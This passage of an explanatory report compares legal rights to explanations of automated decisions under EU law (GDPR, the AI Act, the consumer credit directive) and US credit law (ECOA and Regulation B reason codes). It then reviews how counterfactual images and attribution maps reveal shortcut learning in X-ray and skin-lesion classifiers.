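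Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right, so it may add little to the directive for most consumer loans. It could matter more to a job applicant rejected after software ranked the candidates. Article 86 covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The areas on that list include employment, education, law enforcement and creditworthiness, according to usd, a German consultancy.

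### When Article 86 applies

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These sections contain the classification of high-risk systems and most of the duties of the companies that supply and use them. For systems on the Annex III list, they apply from 2 December 2027. Many summaries of the Act give this as the new date for high-risk systems, which could suggest that the right to an explanation also has to wait until then.

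On a straightforward reading, the right to an explanation in Article 86 (Chapter IX) has applied since 2 August 2026. That is the AI Act's general application date under Article 113, and the amendment did not change it or create an exception for Article 86. The Service Desk's text of the article, as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* also shows the general date as unchanged, though it does not discuss Article 86 separately.

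A bank could argue that applicants cannot yet rely on the Article 86 right to an explanation. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions, so the bank's system would not legally be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Annex III list, and that the legislators would have postponed the right if they had wanted to.

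The other argument rests on Article 111, which the same regulation amended. The AI Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. This group includes every credit-scoring system in use today. Taken literally, the provision would leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to until December 2027. However, the Act's prohibitions still apply, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless of design changes.

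A narrower reading would exempt existing systems only from the special requirements for high-risk AI. Recital 39 of the amendment supports this reading by describing the exemption as a grace period for providers, the companies that supply the systems. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's guide, describes it as an exemption from "high-risk obligations". A right that an affected person holds against a bank arguably falls outside those obligations. The date of August 2026 is well supported, but until a court or the Commission settles the point, it is less certain that an applicant could enforce the right against an existing system.

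### Would a counterfactual be enough?

Suppose Ana asks for an explanation under the GDPR and the bank replies, "We would have approved your application if you had not missed a payment." The reply is short, easy to understand and correct according to the bank's formula. It also fits the Court of Justice's remark about varying the data. But it does not tell her that the bank used her income and her years in the job, and the Court requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their personal data went into the decision.

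This omission could keep her from finding a mistake. Suppose she really earns €45,000, but a clerk typed €30,000. With the right figure she would score 9 − 3 + 2 = 8 and get the loan despite the missed payment. The bank's sentence would still be a correct counterfactual for the data in its file, but it would give her no reason to check the income entry. The bank could easily solve this problem by listing the data it used, with the recorded values.

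A second problem is that the bank can choose which counterfactual to send, since none of the three laws specifies which one an applicant should receive or how to measure the size of a change. A counterfactual also describes one consequence of a procedure rather than the procedure itself. The Court's remark suggests that this can be enough in some cases, but a cautious bank would add a sentence explaining that income and years in the job add points, missed payments subtract them, and approval requires 8 points.

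CK's case shows why advice that is good for recourse can be bad for contesting a decision. The data about CK included her date of birth, address and sex. If she would have passed with an address in another district, a recourse method would probably discard that answer, because she is unlikely to move house for a €10 phone contract. But she might need it to argue that the assessment was unreasonable. The Court said the right's main purpose was to enable people to express their view and contest the decision, and did not mention helping them obtain a better one.

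So a company that sends only the useful counterfactuals may leave out the grounds for a complaint, as holding race fixed would have done for the law student. To serve both purposes, a company could send a counterfactual for each kind of data that could have changed the result, and mark the ones the person can act on.

A counterfactual cannot supply everything that the directive and the AI Act require. The directive requires a lender to explain the risks of automated processing, which a counterfactual does not describe. Article 86 of the AI Act concerns the system's role in a wider procedure, but a counterfactual explains only the model's output. If a reviewer refuses the applicant who scored 7, the bank can use the formula to show that one more point would have brought automatic approval, but it has to ask the reviewer why they refused and how much weight they gave to the score.

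European credit law also limits the proposal by Wachter and colleagues that lenders treat a counterfactual as a promise. Under Article 18(6) of the directive, a lender may provide credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet the obligations. If Ana follows the advice but a retrained model predicts that she is likely to default, the bank may be legally unable to keep its promise. It could promise not to raise the passing score for a year, for instance, but it would still have to assess her again.

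BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, demands insights that enable consumers to "effectively challenge" AI decisions in its position paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). By this standard, the missed-payment sentence is not enough on its own if the fault lies elsewhere. There is still little official detail on what a good answer looks like, though CMS, a law firm, reported that the Dutch data protection authority planned to issue further guidance on the right to explanation in 2026. The GDPR may also change, as usd expects agreement on a separate set of amendments in the first half of 2027.

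### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Even a complete explanation of a decision does not show whether it was right. The bank can explain Ana's refusal by stating that she scored 5 and that it refuses anyone who scores below 6. To justify the refusal, it would have to show that missed payments predict default, that a deduction of 3 points is reasonable, and that it may lawfully use each item of data.

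Suppose a lender tells a woman that it would have approved her if she had been a man. This is an excellent explanation because it is short and shows what the model depends on, but it does not justify the refusal. Under recital 31 of the consumer credit directive, lenders should not discriminate on the grounds listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, although they may offer different conditions if objective criteria duly justify them. The counterfactual therefore gives her a reason to complain, and the lender needs evidence from outside the model to defend itself.

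A company needs to explain how it actually reached a decision before it justifies that decision. Applicants care whether the bank treated them properly, and most have no interest in its arithmetic, but a justification alone is not enough because a company can write a respectable one for a decision that it reached in some other way. For example, Dun & Bradstreet could defend equal weighting as a fair principle even if the assessment that the operator used did not follow it.

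European law requires some justification, though mostly outside the right to an explanation. Under Article 18(3) of the directive, the information in a credit assessment must be relevant, accurate, and necessary and proportionate to the loan. Lenders must also document their procedures and the information they use. An applicant who receives one counterfactual can seldom judge whether a lender meets these standards, because that requires evidence about many applicants and whether they repaid. A data protection authority can more easily check how a company handles personal data, because Article 58 of the GDPR entitles it to obtain from the company all the information it needs for its work.

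## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give refused applicants reasons long before the Court of Justice found a right to an explanation in the GDPR. Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. Whenever a lender takes "adverse action", such as refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit, it must send an adverse action notice that either states the reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. The duty applies whether software or a loan officer made the decision, so adding a human reviewer does not remove it.

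The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B and in its official commentary on section 1002.9, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) describes two purposes that courts and Congress have given for the notice. Lenders who know they must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can try to improve their credit or correct a mistake.

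### "Specific" and "principal"

Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, including the principal ones. A lender may not simply say that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score or that the refusal followed internal policy, since either statement would apply to almost anyone it refuses. Under the commentary, the reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which in effect makes faithfulness a legal requirement.

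The commentary sets no fixed number of principal reasons, but states that disclosing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must disclose every principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was one, the notice must include it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. Recourse methods discard features that people cannot change, but a lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant cannot change it.

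When a lender combines a score with human judgement, the reasons for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If Ana's bank were American, it would take her reasons from the formula, because her score alone led to the refusal. If an applicant scored 7 and the reviewer then refused them, the bank would have to give reasons from both the formula and the review.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a separate disclosure when a lender relies on a credit report, a record of someone's borrowing that a specialist company compiles. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant. These factors explain the score, while the ECOA reasons explain the lender's decision. For example, a lender might refuse a woman with a good credit score because she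 has changed jobs three times in a year. The factors that lowered her score might be a short credit history and high card balances, which had nothing to do with the refusal. The commentary therefore does not let lenders substitute the FCRA list for the ECOA reasons.

### From a score to reason codes

Many lenders score applicants with a scorecard, a table that awards points for each feature. To choose the reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points with those of a reference applicant, usually an average over some group. The loss on feature j is

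Lⱼ = rⱼ − sⱼ

where sⱼ is the applicant's points for that feature and rⱼ is the reference applicant's. The lender ranks the losses and reports the largest. Each feature has a reason code, a number linked to a standard phrase such as "length of credit history", which the software prints in the notice.

The commentary allows a lender to compare an applicant with either the average of those who scored at or slightly above the passing score or the average of all applicants. It also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results. Suppose a lender requires 200 points and Dora scores 180. The figures in brackets are the points she loses against each average.

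| Feature | Dora's record | Dora's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments in the past two years | One | 40 | 42 (2) | 58 (18) |
| Card balances as a share of credit limits | 70% | 25 | 37 (12) | 33 (8) |
| Age of oldest account | 3 years | 20 | 30 (10) | 24 (4) |
| Income | $45,000 | 45 | 46 (1) | 60 (15) |
| Recent applications for credit | None | 50 | 47 (−3) | 40 (−10) |
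| Total | | 180 | 202 (22) | 215 (35) |

If the lender reports two reasons and compares Dora with applicants who just passed, her notice will list her card balances and the age of her oldest account. If it compares her with all applicants, the notice will list her late payment and her income. The two notices share no reasons, although the score and the decision are the same. With four reasons, both would list the same four features in a different order, but with a model that uses dozens of features, the lists could differ much more.

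The reference applicant acts as an unstated foil. The first notice explains why Dora did worse than people who barely got a loan, and the second explains why she did worse than the average applicant. If the lender refuses most people, the average applicant might also be refused, and in that case the second notice would not explain why Dora was refused rather than approved. Regulation B does not require the lender to say which comparison it made, so Dora cannot tell which one her notice is based on.

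In a scorecard that adds up points, the points an applicant loses on each feature, compared with the average of all applicants, equal that feature's SHAP value with the sign reversed. A neural network has no separate points for each feature, so a lender has to estimate these losses with SHAP or a similar method. The lender still has to choose a reference applicant, and also has to check that the estimates are accurate.

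### Reasons without amounts

Dora needs 20 more points to qualify. Suppose the scorecard gives 25 points for card balances above 60% of her limits, 35 for balances between 30% and 60%, and 50 for anything lower. If she reads "card balances" in the notice and cuts hers from 70% to 50%, she gains only 10 points and the lender refuses her again. The lender does not have to tell her that she needs to get below 30%. The commentary does not even require it to say whether a value was too high or too low, so the notice can list "length of residence" without adding "too short".

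A principal reason may also be a factor that could not have changed the decision alone. If the scorecard gives at most 35 points for the age of the oldest account, even a very old account would raise Dora's score only to 195. The notice may also omit her easiest way to get approved. Suppose she made her late payment 20 months ago and a clean record earns 70 points. In four months the late payment will no longer count, and her score will rise to 210 if nothing else changes. The notice based on a comparison with applicants who just passed doesn't mention late payments, because those applicants lost nearly as many points for them as she did.

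### The Bureau's two circulars

Scorecards make it easy to find accurate reasons, but many newer models do not. In May 2022 the CFPB addressed this problem in a circular, a policy statement for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. The CFPB said that lenders have the same duties whatever technology they use, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. Lenders therefore could not use an algorithm so complex that it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons for a refusal.

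The CFPB's guidance did not ban black-box models. In a footnote, the CFPB acknowledged that some lenders use post hoc explanations, but warned that these only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. It did not say what validation would be enough.

The second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with lenders who tick boxes on the sample form in Regulation B. A lender may not tick the closest reason if it is not the real one. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender thinks profession predicts income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to name the type of shop or goods instead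 of writing "purchasing history". The CFPB argued that, because lenders need not explain why a factor counts, precision matters most when the factor's connection with repayment is not obvious.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It withdrew 67 documents that day, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The notice lists the two circulars without discussing their content. The CFPB said that it now wants to issue guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and that it is cutting its enforcement back to what the law requires. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but does not appear to have reissued either circular.

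The withdrawal did not change lenders' legal duties to applicants. The circulars had created no duties of their own, and the passages they relied on remain in ECOA, Regulation B and the commentary. Other federal agencies and state attorneys general can still enforce the law, and applicants can sue. But lenders no longer have an official statement of how the existing rules apply to complex models, and the main federal regulator is less likely to pursue lenders who misapply them.

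In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July. Summaries by two law firms, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, list three main changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. But one of the changes could make the reasons less useful as evidence. The amended regulation no longer recognises disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be illegal because it falls more heavily on a protected group, even if nobody intended that. If a notice cites the age of a car and this factor mostly excludes one ethnic group, applicants will have a weaker case under the regulation. Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the law.

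In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other agencies replaced their guidance on managing the risks of models with new principles. They also rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged, but the OCC recognises in it that opaque systems can make an outcome harder to explain.

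Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the OCC's framework does not address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. ECOA already entitles applicants to reasons, so the weakness lies more in supervision than in the law. The framework may also be the wrong target for complaints about ordinary credit models, because the OCC (2026) wrote it mainly for generative AI and autonomous agents and applies the April principles to other models.

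### Rudin's case and the FICO challenge

A lender with an interpretable model can read the reasons for a refusal from the model itself, so it does not have to validate an approximation. Rudin has proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version of her proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She expects good interpretable models to be common because, for many datasets, many different models predict almost equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. This is a reason to look for an interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee that a good one exists for every lender's data.

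In 2018 FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, organised the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with Google and several universities. Entrants received anonymised records of about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit secured on their homes, and had to predict who would fail to repay on time. The organisers expected entrants to build black-box models and explain them.

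Rudin and her team at Duke University submitted an interpretable model instead. It divided the features into small groups, calculated a risk score for each group and combined the scores into an overall risk, so that a reader could follow every step. The team reported that it was as accurate as neural networks. The model's software could also explain a prediction with a short rule, and every applicant in the data who met the rule's conditions had received the same prediction. FICO gave the team a special award. The winners, from IBM, had also used short, readable rules.

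This is good evidence that lenders do not always need a black box, but it comes from one dataset that suited simple models. The records contained 23 features that experts had already derived from people's credit histories, one of which was a risk estimate from another model. An applicant who learns that this estimate was too low still does not know why. The result is weaker evidence about lenders who use raw records of thousands of bank transactions.

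Lenders can also reply that small differences in accuracy are worth a lot of money. If a lender makes 100,000 loans, a model that lowers the default rate from 5% to 4.8% prevents 200 defaults. It might also identify reliable borrowers whom a simpler model would refuse, and who would presumably rather have a loan than a clear explanation of why they were refused. Rudin's milder proposal answers this objection fairly well, because it would make lenders measure the difference in accuracy instead of assuming it.

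Using an interpretable model does not settle which reasons to report. Dora's scorecard is as readable as a model can be, yet it produced two lawful notices with no reasons in common. She could resolve this if the lender gave her the scorecard, but Regulation B does not require that, and a lender may want to keep it secret. Moshkovitz and colleagues' objection that nobody can build an interpretable equivalent of a large language model is weaker here, since a bank can score a loan without a large language model.

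### What a counterfactual would add

A counterfactual would supply the amounts that the notice leaves out. For example, "We would have approved you with card balances below 30% of your limits" gives Dora a target. A counterfactual is also easier to validate than an estimate of each feature's importance, because the lender only has to run the model on the changed application and check whether the result is an approval. This check works even if the model is a black box, so the CFPB's warning about approximations applies less to counterfactuals than to SHAP values.

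A counterfactual would not be a safe substitute for the notice. "We would have approved you without the late payment" is true and useful, but if the lender compares Dora with people who just passed, the statement omits both principal reasons, and Regulation B forbids that omission. The notice is also better at revealing that a lender uses a questionable factor, because the lender must disclose every principal reason, even one the applicant could not change. The commentary does not stop a lender from sending the principal reasons and adding a counterfactual for each one that could have reversed the decision.

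Rudin, like Barocas and colleagues, doubts that a lender can tell which change would be easiest for a particular applicant. If Dora had the scorecard, she could work that out herself, which is a strong argument for giving applicants the model when it is simple enough to use.

The list of reasons or a counterfactual may not show Dora the data that the lender holds about her, so she could miss a mistake like the one in Ana's recorded income. If the mistake comes from a credit report, the FCRA lets her get a free copy of the report and dispute the mistake. Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct errors.

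## X-ray and skin-image classifiers: finding a model's faults with altered images

Developers can use explanations to look for mistakes in a model, which affect everyone it classifies. Accuracy tests often miss these mistakes because the test images usually contain the same misleading cues as the training images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on markers that differed between hospitals. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, so the network could make a good guess just by recognising the hospital.

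### COVID-19 detectors at other hospitals

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these groups had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and the rest from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the X-rays, therefore predicted the disease.

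They built two datasets to study the problem. The mixed dataset combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 other X-rays from a single American hospital. The Spanish dataset should have been safer, because all its images came from the Valencia region.

DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), includes a fuller version of the study and reports the results as the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a network scores a random COVID-19 image higher than a random image without the disease. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1.

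| Training data | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed dataset | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish dataset | 0.995 | 0.70 |

On images from other hospitals, the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing in one case and 60% in the other. Nine other network designs had similar gaps, including three created specifically for COVID-19.

The drop suggested shortcuts but did not identify them. To do that, DeGrave and colleagues first made attribution maps, which colour each pixel by its contribution to the output. Their method, Expected Gradients, gives pixel i the value

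φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, measured at x′ + α(x − x′)

x is the X-ray to explain, x′ is a reference X-ray from someone without COVID-19, and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the reference has faded into x. The derivative measures how strongly the network's output f responds to the pixel at that point. The average covers many references and values of α. The references serve as a foil, much as the average applicant does in an American credit notice.

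Some maps highlighted the lungs, where the disease shows, but they also often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side and the edges of the image. In one COVID-19 image, the only highlighted region was the diaphragm.

A map shows which parts of an image the network relies on, but not which features in those parts matter. The researchers therefore trained another pair of networks to turn X-rays without COVID-19 into X-rays with it, and the reverse. These networks changed how cloudy the lungs looked, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed lettering and changed the brightness of the borders. They were trained without access to the classifiers, so their changes showed only which shortcuts in the datasets the classifiers could have used.

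Editing the X-rays by hand gave more direct evidence. When the researchers copied the lettering from a COVID-19 image onto a COVID-negative one, the classifier's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. The opposite swap lowered the estimate for the COVID-19 image only from nearly 100% to 99%, so the classifier was also using other evidence. Both swaps had significantly more effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the classifier's estimated odds of COVID-19 by more than 600.

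Testing a classifier at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. In both datasets, COVID-19 was more common among the men than among the women. When DeGrave retrained the networks to recognise a patient's sex, they achieved an AUC of at least 0.94 on both datasets. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore use the patient's sex as a shortcut and score just as well at another hospital. DeGrave concludes that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from signs of the disease.

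Several groups that built such detectors also published attribution maps, but each group did so for only one to three X-rays and reported no shortcuts. DeGrave recommends examining a large sample of images instead.

### Training a generator against a classifier

A counterfactual explanation of a classifier has to involve that classifier. Searching directly for the smallest change to the pixels tends to produce an adversarial example, in which nobody can see what changed. A generator, a network that produces images, can avoid this by learning what real images look like. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used this approach to audit classifiers that look for melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. They adapted a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, which trains a generator for one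 classifier while the classifier itself stays fixed:

1. Take a real photograph and pick a target from ten ranges of the classifier's output, such as a 90% to 100% probability of melanoma.
2. Have the generator alter the photograph.
3. Have a second network, the discriminator, judge whether the result looks real. The discriminator learns at the same time, by trying to tell real photographs from generated ones.
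4. Run the classifier on the altered photograph and penalise the generator if the output misses the target.
5. Have the generator turn the altered photograph back into the original, and penalise any difference.
6. Adjust the generator's weights to lower its total penalty, and repeat with other photographs.

The total penalty is

L = λ₁ × L(realism) + λ₂ × L(target) + λ₃ × L(reconstruction)

The reconstruction penalty keeps the rest of the picture in place, because a generator that replaced the mole with a different one could not recover the original. DeGrave and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ to 1. They lowered λ₃ to 3, from the 100 that the method's inventors had suggested, so that people could see the changes.

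These penalties all allow changes that the classifier ignores, as long as the generator can reverse them and the result looks real. The original method encouraged such changes, because its discriminator compared each generated image with real images that the classifier scored in the target range. Suppose most images with a high melanoma score happen to include a ruler, which the classifier ignores. The generator would learn to draw rulers, and a reader would wrongly conclude that rulers raised the score.

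DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator so that it compares generated images with real images of every score. They also made a benign and a malignant version of each photograph and compared the two with each other instead of with the original. If the generator blurs every image, for example, both versions are blurred, so the blur does not count as a difference.

### What two dermatologists saw

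The audit covered five classifiers: two smartphone apps, two academic models and a smaller copy of a competition winner. DeGrave and colleagues trained two generators for each classifier, one for ordinary photographs and one for dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. Each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train.

Two dermatologists then compared the benign and malignant versions of 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs for each classifier, 960 pairs in all. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which version the classifier had labelled malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described the differences. At first they used their own words, and the researchers later turned these descriptions into a list that the dermatologists could choose from and add to.

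The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. Darker lesions made the classifiers, like dermatologists, more likely to predict melanoma. The one exception was ModelDerm, an academic model, on dermoscopic images, which were not in its training data. Some classifiers also responded to other signs that dermatologists use, such as several colours in one lesion or a bluish-white veil over it.

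Other differences had little to do with the lesion. Depending on the classifier, hair, brown spots or grooves in the surrounding skin could change the result. The overall pinkness of the image differed in 42% of one classifier's dermoscopic pairs. To check this, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images. Pinker colours moved one classifier's output towards benign and another's towards malignant, which matched the pattern in the pairs. The researchers could not check most of the other differences this way, because they had no reliable tool for changing a single feature, such as the pattern of pigment.

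In ordinary photographs, the second most common difference was darker skin around the lesion, which made a melanoma prediction more likely. This could mean the classifiers overestimate the risk for people with dark skin, or that they react to poor lighting. The generators do not separate these two explanations, so a developer would need further tests to decide whether to collect more images of dark skin or standardise the lighting.

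The number of pairs that show a difference is also only a rough guide to its importance. Dermatologists may miss a subtle change that has a large effect, and they may have no word for a pattern that only a computer uses. The 960 pairs were the cleaner cases, because the researchers used a photograph only if the generators for all five classifiers had altered it successfully.

### Diffusion models

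Newer methods often replace the adversarial generator with a diffusion model. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes the training, which adds random noise to real images in small steps until only noise is left, and teaches a network to reverse each step. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, use such a network to alter an existing image. In outline, the process is as follows:

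1. Add noise to the image, but stop partway so that its overall layout survives.
2. Use the diffusion model to remove a little of the noise.
3. Nudge the image in the direction that raises the classifier's output for the target class, while penalising distance from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise is gone.

The same diffusion model can work with different classifiers, whereas the skin audit needed a new generator for each one. But guidance from an ordinary classifier can still produce meaningless changes, as in an adversarial example. Augustin and colleagues therefore add a second classifier that is robust to adversarial examples. This makes the images more realistic, but they may then partly reflect the features the second classifier uses. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for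 a second classifier by first using an attribution method to find the region to change.

Diffusion models also add irrelevant changes, because once the noise has wiped out a detail, the model fills the gap with something typical of its training images. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, measured such side effects in several kinds of generator, including their own, which is closely related to a diffusion model. Their generator shows how an X-ray would have looked if one fact had been different, such as the direction from which the X-rays passed through the patient. When they changed only this direction, a separate classifier recognised the new direction in 99.6% of the images, but its prediction of whether there was fluid around the lungs matched the original record in only 72.6%. Some of these mismatches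 may be the classifier's own errors. The rival generators scored 71% to 76% on the same measure.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) avoids the problem by not using a generator. The method starts with an image that the classifier calls healthy, finds similar images, and copies in the parts of them that mattered to the classifier until the output changes to "diseased". The paper argues that these composites need not be clinically plausible, because an audit is about the classifier rather than the disease. That is right if the aim is to locate the decision boundary, but a developer deciding which faults to fix first still needs to know whether real patients' images could trigger them.

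### Planting the fault first

The COVID-19 audit was likely to find shortcuts because the researchers had chosen models whose training data made shortcuts almost inevitable. To find out how reliably explanations reveal faults, researchers have to introduce the faults deliberately.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on pictures in which every bird had a sky background and every dog a bamboo forest. The network then sorted empty backgrounds into the two classes with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background. The attribution methods highlighted the backgrounds, but they were much less useful for another bug, in which 10% of the training images had the wrong label. The map for a mislabelled image looked much the same as the map from a network trained with the correct label, with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 on a scale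 where 1 means identical.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for dog-breed classifiers and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one for sale. With two of the three attribution methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound classifier and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With the third, both medians were 3. People rejected classifiers with other bugs more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Testers may not be able to spot such errors in X-rays, because most would not know the right answer.

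In these tests, the fault was easy to see once the map highlighted it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three shortcuts in X-rays and dog photographs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding a shortcut to images from other classes made the model assign more than 85% of them to the class paired with that shortcut.

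Attribution maps of tagged images usually highlighted the tag, but they also highlighted it for sound models that did not use it. On dog photographs, the maps' similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag was 0.71 to 0.88 for faulty models and 0.73 to 0.81 for sound ones. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it, which makes the swaps in the COVID-19 audit important. All the attribution methods performed poorly on the blur.

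For the 2022 study, researchers also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts, such as "stripes" | 4 | 3 | 2 |
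| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The explanations made people like the faulty model less, but no group rejected it without a warning. When warned, only the group that saw named concepts rejected it. This helps reconcile the study with the wolf and husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, where snow was easy to see and many of the students had suspected it from the start.

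*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. The 2022 data do not rule this out. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four attribution methods produced different maps for faulty and sound models, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But a developer usually has no sound copy of the model for comparison, and may not realise that its maps are unusual.

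Neither study by Adebayo and colleagues tested counterfactual images. The skin audit suggests that counterfactual images can do better at revealing faults that affect the whole picture, since the dermatologists noticed the pink tint without a list of suspected faults. But nobody had planted the faults in those classifiers, so there is no way to tell how many the dermatologists missed.

### From a suspected shortcut to a better model

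Once an explanation suggests a shortcut, the developer changes the training data to remove it, retrains the model and tests it on images where the shortcut no longer helps. If the retrained model does no better than the original, the developer needs another hypothesis.

DeGrave went through this cycle with the COVID-19 detectors. Because lettering was a suspected shortcut, DeGrave first cropped each X-ray to its central 75% and retrained the networks. They did no better at other hospitals. The swaps had shown that the lettering mattered, so the networks had probably switched to other shortcuts. DeGrave then trained them on COVID-19 and other images from the same Spanish hospitals and the same period. This dataset was about a twentieth the size of the original Spanish one, but training on it raised the AUC on the mixed dataset from 0.70 to 0.80. The attribution maps moved towards the lungs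 but still highlighted some shortcuts.

Better data may not be available, for example when a disease is rare. Counterfactual images are another way to break the link between a shortcut and a diagnosis. In a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation, a person or another model checks whether each generated image belongs to its new class. Suppose a generator makes a photograph of a harmless mole pinker, and the classifier then predicts melanoma. A dermatologist can see that the mole is still harmless, so the developer adds the pink version to the training data, labelled "benign". Once the training data contains enough such examples, pinkness no longer predicts melanoma.

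Delzer and Bender compared this method with four other repairs on small sets of synthetic and real images with very strong shortcuts. It improved the models most consistently, and repairs based on explanations generally did better than the others. Bender helped invent the method, so an independent comparison would be useful. The other four methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. People seldom have time to label every image, and an automatic labelling tool worked poorly when exceptions to the shortcut were rare.

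Xing and colleagues also report that their generated X-rays could reveal a classifier's reliance on a shortcut and help reduce it. Both 2026 studies tested repairs on existing datasets, which provide weaker evidence than results from patients in a clinic.

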